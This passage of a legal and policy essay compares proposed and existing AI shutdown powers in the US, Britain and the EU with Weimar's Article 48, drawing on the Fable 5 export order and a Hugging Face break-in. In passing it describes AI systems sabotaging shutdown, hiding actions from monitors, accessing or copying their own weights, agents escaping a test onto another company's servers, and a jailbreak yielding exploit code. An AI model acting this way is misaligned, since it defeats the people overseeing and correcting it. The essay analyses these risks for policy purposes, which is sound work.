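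OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and called it "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, quotes Lieu describing the bill as urgent legislation for a model that has "gone rogue". But Lieu's copy of the text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the drafters had probably written most of the bill before they heard of the break-in that publicized it.

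### What the American bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to a company that runs an AI system developed with computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company is covered only if it also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

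The secretary of homeland security could give an order only after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
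- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Only the second of these requires harm. A system that quietly pursued the wrong goal in a minor task would seem to fit the fourth, so the secretary would have wide discretion over what counts as an emergency. The bill is stricter about timing. The incident must already have occurred, so a prediction of harm would not be enough, although Politico described a power over models "that the government deems too dangerous" and the sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

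The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas this one began inside a test. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) A government lawyer could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents reached another company's servers. That is reasonable, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exception still applied.

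The agents had also used a model that OpenAI had not released. Such a model has no outside customers or revenue, so it is doubtful that the bill would cover it. Even a newly released model might not be covered at first, because the revenue test uses the previous year's figures. The secretary could address this problem by rule, since the bill requires annual updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems. But the bill does not give the secretary the same power over the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could narrow the exception for testing.

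### Orders and penalties

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom would have to agree. The secretary could then order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill's examples include ordering a developer to stop running the system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut it down. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary could presumably order a slowdown instead.

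The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, tell users about it where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, for example through an inspection or audit. The company would also have to preserve the system's weights, which would make a shutdown reversible, at least technically, because the company could restart the same model if someone lifted the order.

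A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations of the bill. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum penalty could ruin it. A company earning $20 billion a year would take in nearly $55 million a day and could, in theory, pay the penalty and keep the system running. The secretary would have to give notice and the opportunity for a hearing before imposing a penalty, so during the first days of an emergency the government would depend on the company's cooperation, or on the attorney general persuading a federal court to step in.

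### Who could end an American order

The secretary would have to send Congress a report setting out the finding behind the order, each action ordered and the company concerned. The bill requires this report "upon" an order, which suggests urgency but sets no deadline, whereas Article 48 required the president to inform the Reichstag "immediately". The public might learn less than Congress, because the bill exempts non-public information obtained from companies from disclosure under freedom of information laws.

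The bill does not specify what Congress should do with the report. An order has no end date, nobody has to renew it, and Congress has no vote on it.

Existing law would give Congress no special way to revoke these orders. The secretary could give them without a declared national emergency, so the National Emergencies Act would not apply, and Congress could not use the fast-track joint resolution it used against the border and tariff emergencies. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a quick way to overturn agency rules, but it excludes rules that apply to a particular company, and it also requires a joint resolution. To end an order, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law, and it would need two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoed it.

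The company has more options than Congress, although the time limits are short. Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on 1 March. The company has until noon on 3 March to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while the secretary considers the petition. If the company petitions at the deadline and gets no answer by 8 March, the petition counts as refused under the bill. The company also has until 30 April to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order.

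The court deadline runs from the date of the order, which could matter a great deal because the order never expires. A shutdown that was proportionate in March might be pointless by August, after the company had fixed the fault. By then the company would have missed both deadlines in the bill. If the secretary refused to lift the order, the company might still sue under general administrative law, but it would have to persuade a court that the 60-day limit did not bar its suit.

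Only the company could use these procedures. A hospital that relied on the system would get notice of the shutdown if practicable, but the bill would not let it petition the secretary or the court. The court would review whether the order was lawful, and an unnecessary order can be lawful, particularly if judges defer to the secretary on technical matters. Congress would have no ready way to end such an order.

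Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the official House record. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The outlet's description of the bill matches the July draft on the cost and revenue thresholds, incident reporting and penalties. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and their party will control the House from January.

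A new version could add an end date or a vote, but the public argument has been about other matters. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject any bill that stops states from going further than federal standards, which it notes puts him at odds with another bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, that bill would bar states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. Lieu is also drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

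### Britain's new clause 12

A few weeks before the Hugging Face incident, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power for Britain as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting essential services from cyber attacks. Eleven other MPs supported his new clause 12: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

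The clause in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have let ministers make regulations empowering the secretary of state to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system, but would not itself have created that power. Any parliamentary vote would have been on these general regulations, probably long before an emergency, and not on a particular shutdown.

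The secretary of state could act if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

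This trigger was usually harder to meet than the American one, because a hidden capability or an unintended goal would not have been enough. But the minister would not have had to wait for deaths or financial losses, and could also have acted when people used an AI system for an attack. Like the American bill, the clause would probably have missed an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it applied only to AI systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which excluded an unreleased model in an internal test. The minister would also have had trouble shutting down a data centre in another country.

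Under new clause 12, the secretary of state would have had seven days after an order to lay a report before Parliament and take "all reasonable steps" to arrange a debate in each house. The Civil Contingencies Act also sets a seven-day limit, but regulations made under it lapse unless both houses approve them in that time. An order under clause 12 would not have lapsed without approval, and neither house would have had a binding vote on it. The clause also had no rule for recalling Parliament.

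The courts would have had a larger role. The High Court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the government's requirements, and ordered compensation. But operators could have applied to it under this clause only when officials used enforcement powers, such as closing premises over a suspected breach of the regulations. An operator who obeyed the original order could therefore have had worse access to a remedy than one who resisted, because it would apparently have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, which is narrower and seldom leads to compensation.

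The clause set no end date for a shutdown, and before a data centre could restart, its operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. These are sensible precautions after a real emergency, but they would also have applied if the minister had been wrong about the danger.

The Commons debated the clause along with other amendments on 16 June 2026, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records, but MPs did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, on a digital sovereignty strategy, a register of hostile states and the sharing of information with foreign authorities. The government won all three, and the bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

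### What the British government proposed instead

The bill reached the Lords on 25 June and went into committee on 1 September, according to compliancehub.wiki (2026). Several peers wanted it to cover AI more directly. An amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have added "an AI product or service" to the regulated digital services. In early September, peers also called for emergency powers such as an AI kill switch, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

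The government chose a different approach. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) that ministers were considering how the bill could address the risk of losing control of AI systems. His examples were reporting near misses, reducing risks that spread between organisations, and learning from incidents. He also said officials were planning the government's response in case AI agents caused serious harm. His statement did not propose a shutdown power or a role for Parliament in ending a shutdown.

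On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026), a critic, thought it went much further. By her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems or make the companies test them, and penalise companies that refused. An AI developer could come under the rules as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.

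Both accounts describe powers to investigate rather than to shut a system down, and they may be describing the same amendment from different perspectives. Smith's complaint about timing is harder to dismiss, because the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments. She expected that the only real chance for either house to examine it would be on 26 October, a week after it was tabled. Parliament would decide on broad powers before seeing the regulations that would determine how ministers used them.

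Although new clause 12 was rejected, the bill may still give the government much of the power that Sobel proposed, without the report and debates he attached to it. Part 4 lets the secretary of state give directions in the interests of national security, and the bill covers data centres. Whether a minister could use such a direction to switch off an AI system would depend largely on how courts read Part 4, since a power to protect a network does not obviously include a power to close a data centre.

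In late October the bill was near the end of its passage through the Lords. According to compliancehub.wiki, it would probably become law in late 2026, with most of its effects starting only around 2028.

### The European Commission's power over models

The EU's AI Act has given the European Commission, the EU's executive, a power to restrict AI models since 2 August 2026. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 93 the Commission may request three kinds of action from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

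- comply with the Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request steps to reduce a systemic risk, but Article 93 does not repeat this requirement for withdrawing a model, the strongest measure. General EU law still requires every measure to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect good evidence for a withdrawal.

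Article 93 uses the word "requests", but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. Article 93 is mainly a regulator's power for dealing with risky products, but the Commission could use it to issue an AI emergency order.

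The Act sets no end date for these measures and does not require the Commission to report them to the European Parliament. If an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts leads to a measure, the Commission's AI Office must inform a board of representatives from the member states, but the board cannot revoke the measure.

The Parliament could remove the whole Commission, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. This power is similar to the Reichstag's power to impeach the president, and just as poorly suited to a disagreement over one order. The Parliament also cannot easily legislate against the measure, because in most areas only the Commission can propose EU laws. It does have an advantage over the Reichstag, because the Commission cannot dissolve it.

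The EU's courts provide the main check. A provider has two months to ask them to annul a binding measure, which stays in force in the meantime unless they suspend it. The Commission might argue that a "request" is not binding and so cannot be challenged, but the threat of a fine makes this a weak argument. The courts can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine itself. The Parliament can bring a case without showing that the measure affects it directly, but it would have to argue that the measure was unlawful, not just unwise.

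### Existing American emergency law

The US government has already restricted access to an AI model without H.R. 9917. In the Commons debate of 16 June, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, mentioned the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. She was warning about Britain's dependence on foreign technology and did not name the law behind the decision.

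Congress's options for responding to the Fable 5 decision depend on which law the government used. Export control law is permanent and does not require a declared emergency, so if the government used it, Congress had no emergency to end. If the government used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 act behind Trump's tariffs, Congress could try to end the emergency by joint resolution. Without knowing the legal basis, we can't count the decision as a use of emergency law.

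Earlier uses of emergency statutes did not shut down an AI system. In 2020 Trump used the 1977 act against TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app that uses AI to choose what people see. Federal judges blocked the restrictions because the act does not let a president ban the exchange of "informational materials". An AI company might argue that its model's answers are also informational materials. The act also requires some foreign interest in the property or transaction, so it would be hard to use against an American company serving American customers.

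In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. The order did not restrict any model, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. These limits help explain why Lieu and Moran wanted a new statute for shutting down a domestic system.

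### The rules compared

The newer rules rely much more on courts than Article 48 did, and give legislatures less power. The Reichstag's right to demand revocation proved easy to evade, but Congress would have no equivalent right under H.R. 9917, and neither would Parliament under new clause 12. The table includes the 1977 act because it is the American emergency law most likely to apply to a foreign AI system.

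| Power | Trigger | Duration | Notice to the legislature | Legislature's power to revoke | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 48, Weimar Constitution | Serious disturbance or danger to public order, as judged by the president | No limit | Immediate | Simple majority could demand revocation, which the president had to carry out | Very limited |
| H.R. 9917, United States (in committee) | A covered incident that has already happened | No limit | Report, with no deadline | None, short of a new law | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days |
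| New clause 12, Britain (not adopted) | A compromised network, with AI as a cause and a catastrophic risk | No limit | Report within seven days, followed by debates | None, short of a new law | High Court for enforcement action, ordinary judicial review for the order |
| Article 93, EU AI Act (in force) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | No limit | None required to the European Parliament | None | EU courts, if the provider files within two months |
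| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, United States (in force) | A declared emergency over an unusual foreign threat | One year, renewable by the president | Immediate report, then every six months | Joint resolution, which the president can veto | Federal courts |

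## Whether a legislature should be able to revoke an AI shutdown order

The powers proposed in 2026 give legislatures less control than Article 48 gave the Reichstag, but that is a fault only if legislatures should have a vote on AI shutdown orders. The Weimar record alone can't settle that question, because the decree of 26 July 1930 made law for everyone in Germany, while an AI shutdown order requires one or a few companies to stop running an AI system.

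### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using two of its models. These were Fable 5, released three days earlier, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

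The department had used export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies the likely basis as regulations under a 2018 statute, which let officials impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. If so, the order did not depend on an emergency that Congress could end.

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Once jailbroken, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described this as a serious cyber threat and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could write the same exploit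 code, including much weaker ones. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

### How an AI order differs from a decree

The taxes of July 1930 fell on large groups of voters, which helped produce a majority against them. A shutdown order names one company, which may have few supporters in the legislature. Misusing the order is therefore more like punishing an individual than making a bad law, and courts usually protect individuals better than majorities do. The effects still reach far beyond the company. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

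Congress also had less evidence about the Fable 5 order than the Reichstag had in 1930, when nearly everyone agreed that there was a deficit and members had argued about it for weeks. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026) reported that four days after the order, Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, had not been briefed on the reasons for it, and Senator Angus King had not seen a full justification. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced a bill five weeks later that would give Congress a report on each shutdown but no vote.

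When the Reichstag revoked a tax, officials could stop collecting it and, if necessary, refund it. Revoking an AI shutdown order would instead let a company restart the system, which may bring back the danger if it was real. The company would not have to restart it, and a cautious one might wait. A shutdown is easier to reverse than many decrees if the company has kept the model's weights, but nothing can make up for urgent work that went undone in the meantime.

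An order may also end before a legislature votes on it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Even if the National Emergencies Act had applied and a member had introduced a resolution on the first day, the first house could have waited until 30 June to vote under the act's timetable.

### The case for an override

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation against the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The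 World's Most Powerful*.

None of this proves that the June order was another punishment. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) checked Amazon's findings and agreed that someone could remove the safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). But R Street Institute points out that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. Outsiders had no good way to decide between these explanations. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* makes the same point, saying that when decisions are private and the facts are disputed, it becomes hard to tell even what the government is trying to control.

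A government can also use a shutdown power as a threat. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but did not require them to. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

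A company whose best product is offline is in a poor position to bargain. When Anthropic announced the return of its models, it also promised the government earlier access to future ones and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of this continued existing cooperation, and it may all be sensible. But a government could use a company's weak position to gain control over a strategic technology on terms a legislature would never have approved. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

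A government might also want to shut down an AI service that people use to find information, much as Article 48 allowed officials to censor newspapers. Even a brief shutdown could have an effect in the last week of an election campaign.

Critics of Lieu's bill raised the danger of abuse as soon as he introduced it. Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that it would let the government shut down AI "on a Whim". That is unfair, because the bill requires an incident first, although the incident could be as small as a system hiding one action from a monitor. Ibrahim (2026) objected in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI* that the bill would give the government "sweeping power". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would use AI kill switches, on what and when.

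An override would address the fear of an order that never ends, and it would not delay the government's first response. It would not satisfy critics who want no shutdown power at all. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a separate kill switch bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, and Bolt (2026) agreed with his decision in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*.

People who depend on an AI system have a practical reason to want legislators to be able to revoke a shutdown order. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a business could lose an essential tool overnight unless it has another model ready. Hospitals and public bodies would face the same risk, and Lieu's bill would not let them appeal. These users at least have elected representatives, unlike the foreign users of American models at whom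 the June order was aimed. An opinion article in CyberScoop asked what foreign government would want American AI agents with a remote kill switch, and the possibility of a vote in Congress would do little to reassure such a government.

### The case against

Legislators may have to vote without understanding the danger or even knowing what it is. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a concern that officials could hardly document in public. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the government never raised this. Members would need classified briefings to judge such claims and technical help to understand them. But in June they were uninformed largely because the administration had not told them enough, which is a better reason to brief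 them than to deny them a vote.

Lobbying is harder to deal with. Two days after the order, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the government asking it to lift the controls, according to Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). They argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, and they may well have been right. But a company with a dangerous model would also have good reason to organise such a letter. The company and its customers lose money every day the model is shut down, while the people whom a bad restart would harm don't yet know who they are.

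Members may also vote for reasons unrelated to the AI system, as the Nazis and Communists did when they voted on the taxes of 1930. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Congress might revoke a sound order to embarrass him if his opponents hold the majority, or leave a bad order in place if his allies do.

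Supporters of shutdown powers worry most about speed. Kelly reported that Lord Clement-Jones called his British proposal a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, and ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that after hours or days of persuasion it might be "far too late". The need for speed is a good argument against requiring a vote before the government can act, but not against a revocation rule, because the order would still take effect at once.

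The serious risk is that, after a legislature votes to revoke a shutdown order, the system could copy its weights to computers outside the company's control. A second shutdown order to the company would not get those copies back. The Reichstag never faced this problem, since it could correct a mistaken vote to revoke a tax decree by passing the tax later.

### Leaving it to courts or experts

Courts are well suited to deciding whether a government has singled out a company for a bad reason, as the judge in the Pentagon case did, but less suited to deciding whether an AI model is safe. A court hearing a challenge to the June order would have had to decide whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein doubts that it does, and notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. A company could win or lose on that point regardless of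 whether its model was safe. Courts can also be slow, although in 2020 judges blocked the restrictions on TikTok before these took full effect.

An expert body would at least address the right question. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model.

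Expert testing did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5. American and British officials both reviewed the model before its release, CEPA points out. The NSA thought its safeguards could fail. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre thought they were extraordinarily strong, at least by Anthropic's account, while Britain's AI Security Institute had reported progress towards defeating them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). All three could be right, because a strong safeguard can still fail sometimes. It is hard to know how much failure should lead to a shutdown, and Anthropic concedes that governments have no agreed standard for this. The company has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

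Another problem is that the American testing centre is not independent, since it belongs to the department that issued the order. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wants independent testing instead of reliance on companies' blog posts, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Even an independent body could only estimate how likely and how serious the danger was, and someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept to keep the service running.

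### What each mistake would cost

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose a shutdown costs users $50 million a day, and inspectors need 20 days to find and repair any dangerous fault. Waiting for the inspectors to finish costs $1 billion, whether or not the system is dangerous. If it is dangerous and the company restarts it without waiting, the expected damage is $50 billion.

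Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous. Waiting and restarting cost the same when

*p* × $50 billion = 20 × $50 million,

which gives *p* = 0.02. Below 2 per cent, an immediate restart is cheaper, and above it, waiting is. Put another way, each extra day of shutdown costs as much as a 0.1 per cent chance of the $50 billion loss.

Suppose the company can restart in stages. For the first 20 days it serves only vetted users under close monitoring. This restores 40 per cent of the service's value and carries 5 per cent of the expected damage. The cost in billions of dollars is then 0.6 + 2.5*p*.

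| Probability of danger | Stay off for 20 days | Full restart now | Staged restart | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.63 billion | Full restart |
| 2% | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion | $0.65 billion | Staged restart |
| 5% | $1.00 billion | $2.50 billion | $0.73 billion | Staged restart |
| 10% | $1.00 billion | $5.00 billion | $0.85 billion | Staged restart |
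| 20% | $1.00 billion | $10.00 billion | $1.10 billion | Stay off |

If the system can be restarted in stages, keeping it off has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of danger is above 16 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if it cannot. The threshold rises eightfold because the share of the benefit that the first stage restores is eight times the share of the risk.

This holds only if the danger shrinks when fewer people use the system. That is plausible for a jailbreak, because vetted users are less likely to attempt one. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls. But limiting customers may not reduce the risk of a system escaping control by itself. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, with no customers involved. If the first stage, which offers less than half the benefit, carried the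 full $50 billion risk, the threshold would fall back to 2 per cent.

A good backup also strengthens the case for waiting. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, told Parliament that operators without a backup have an incentive to keep a compromised system running rather than face a blackout. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would have the homeland security secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version. If this cut the daily cost to $10 million, waiting the 20 days would be worthwhile at any probability of danger above 0.4 per cent, unless a staged restart was cheaper still. Customers would also have less reason to press for an early vote.

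People who expect a much worse disaster will reach a different answer from the same evidence. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the threshold falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and no expert can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Choosing between them is largely a judgment about how much risk the public should bear, which is a reason for elected members to have the last word on a long shutdown. That reason is weaker in the first few days, when inspectors are still learning quickly and the shutdown has cost little. If weeks of inspection turn up nothing, the probability of danger should fall while the cost of the shutdown keeps growing.

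A simple vote on the whole order could still produce a poor result. At a 5 per cent probability of danger, members would have to choose between an option costing $1 billion and one costing $2.5 billion, although a staged restart would cost about $0.73 billion. Schwab complains that a yes-or-no vote can block a governor's policy but not improve it, and the same problem arises here.

### Stopping a system and taking it over

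A government might instead order a company to hand over a system, change what it does, or keep it running. Since Lieu's bill does not limit the secretary to the actions it lists, a secretary could argue that putting government staff in charge of a system was a proportionate response to an incident. The bill's title and purpose suggest that it does not allow this, and a court might reject the argument, but the text does not rule it out.

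An order to shut down an AI system for everyone also stops the government from using it, while a takeover of the system gives the government a new power. The February dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests how some officials might want to use that power. For a takeover, Papen's seizure of Prussia, which the State Court limited only after three months, is a better Weimar comparison than the finance decrees.

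The legislature could also end a government takeover of an AI system but leave the system switched off until inspectors had finished, so the risk of an unsafe restart is no reason to deny it a vote. An approval rule makes sense for takeover orders, because a government that wants to keep a new power over a private system should have to win a majority for it. The same applies to an order to redirect a system, for example by removing a company's ban on using it for surveillance.

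Stopping an AI system and redirecting it can be hard to tell apart in practice. After 26 June the government was deciding which American organisations could use Mythos 5 while everyone else waited. The order had begun as a restriction, but it had become a way to allocate a powerful tool, and officials could have used it to favour some companies over their competitors. A legislature would have more reason to intervene at that point than on the first night, when both models were off for everybody.

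An order to keep a system running reverses the risks. Suppose a company wants to switch off a model it considers unsafe, but the government orders it to keep the model running because hospitals or the armed forces rely on it. Revoking the order would let the company switch the model off, but if the legislature failed to act, a possibly dangerous model would stay in use. It would be safer for the order to lapse unless the legislature approved it by a short deadline than for it to last until revoked, as long as the hospitals had something else to use.

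## What would make an override of AI emergency orders effective

An AI emergency order should take effect at once and lapse after about two weeks unless the legislature votes to continue it. Under this rule, the government gains nothing by avoiding the vote. The law also has to stop the government from reissuing the order, closing the legislature or withholding the evidence. It must cover how to restart a system that may be dangerous.

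### Expiry unless the legislature approves

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed emergency powers that expire by default. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) would let the executive act alone for a week if the legislature is sitting, or for two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature approved it.

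Congress has mostly skipped the six-monthly reviews in the National Emergencies Act, and the emergencies have continued regardless. In a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) argued that if emergencies expired without congressional approval, a president who wanted to keep one would demand the vote himself. In 2025, House leaders protected Trump's tariffs from a vote by suspending the count of days toward the deadline. If the tariffs had needed approval to continue, avoiding the vote would have ended them.

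The deadline should run in calendar days from when the order is issued, since a legislature can prolong a deadline counted in session days. It should also be renewable. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of 60, after which the emergency must end even if the danger continues. Ackerman calls such a gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness".

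Expiry has a real cost, which is that a necessary shutdown can lapse because members were slow or could not agree.

### No reissue on the same facts

An expiry date is of little use if the government can immediately reissue the same order, as the events of July 1930 suggest. Ackerman saw a similar danger in his own plan, which would let the security services detain suspects for up to 60 days without the usual evidence. They might release someone and arrest him again right away. He would therefore allow a second arrest only on new evidence and under ordinary criminal law.

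A ban on reissue should depend on the facts behind the order, not its contents. Otherwise a government could add new provisions, as Hindenburg did in his second finance decree, and call the result a new measure. Pennsylvania's phrase "substantially similar facts" is better, though it leaves room for argument. A drafter could tighten it by excluding, as grounds for a new order, anything the government already knew when the first one ended.

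The ban must also apply to orders issued under other laws. Ackerman accepted this point from a critic and concluded that a new emergency statute should repeal or cut back older powers that would let a president avoid it. The export controls behind the Fable 5 order are an example, but they have other uses, so repealing them would be excessive. Barring officials from using them to reimpose a lapsed shutdown would be enough.

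This rule will sometimes do harm by delaying the government's response. Inspectors may decide in the third week that evidence they had in the first showed a much greater danger than they had thought, and the government would then have to persuade the legislature before it could act again.

### A legislature that can meet

Germany's president had dissolved the Reichstag, so it could not vote on the second finance decree for 79 days, whereas South Korea's president could not dissolve the Assembly that voted against him. In a parliamentary country, the law should recall members within a day or two of an AI emergency order, bar dissolution while the order lasts, and keep the old members in office until new ones meet. A government that had lost its majority would have to delay an election, but only for a few weeks if orders are short.

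Nobody can dissolve the US Congress. The president can call both houses back on "extraordinary Occasions", and can adjourn them if they disagree about when to adjourn. No president has used the power to adjourn, but under a revocation rule a president could use it to avoid a vote. Under an approval rule, adjourning Congress would end the president's own order, because the order would lapse without Congress's approval.

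A disaster might keep members from meeting, and an AI system could cause such a disaster by disabling transport or communications. Ackerman mentions Germany's Joint Committee and a 2003 American proposal to let Congress fill vacant seats temporarily, which would need a constitutional amendment. A simpler answer for AI orders is to let a court extend the deadline once, by a few days.

### A vote that a minority can force

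The tariff votes show how much it matters whether members have to vote. Republicans delayed a vote by stopping the House clock, which Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican himself, called "smoke and mirrors", according to The Washington Times (2026). Once the delay ended, the leadership could no longer keep the Canada resolution off the floor because it was "privileged", according to The Daily Signal's *House Votes to Revoke Trump’s Tariff Power* (2026).

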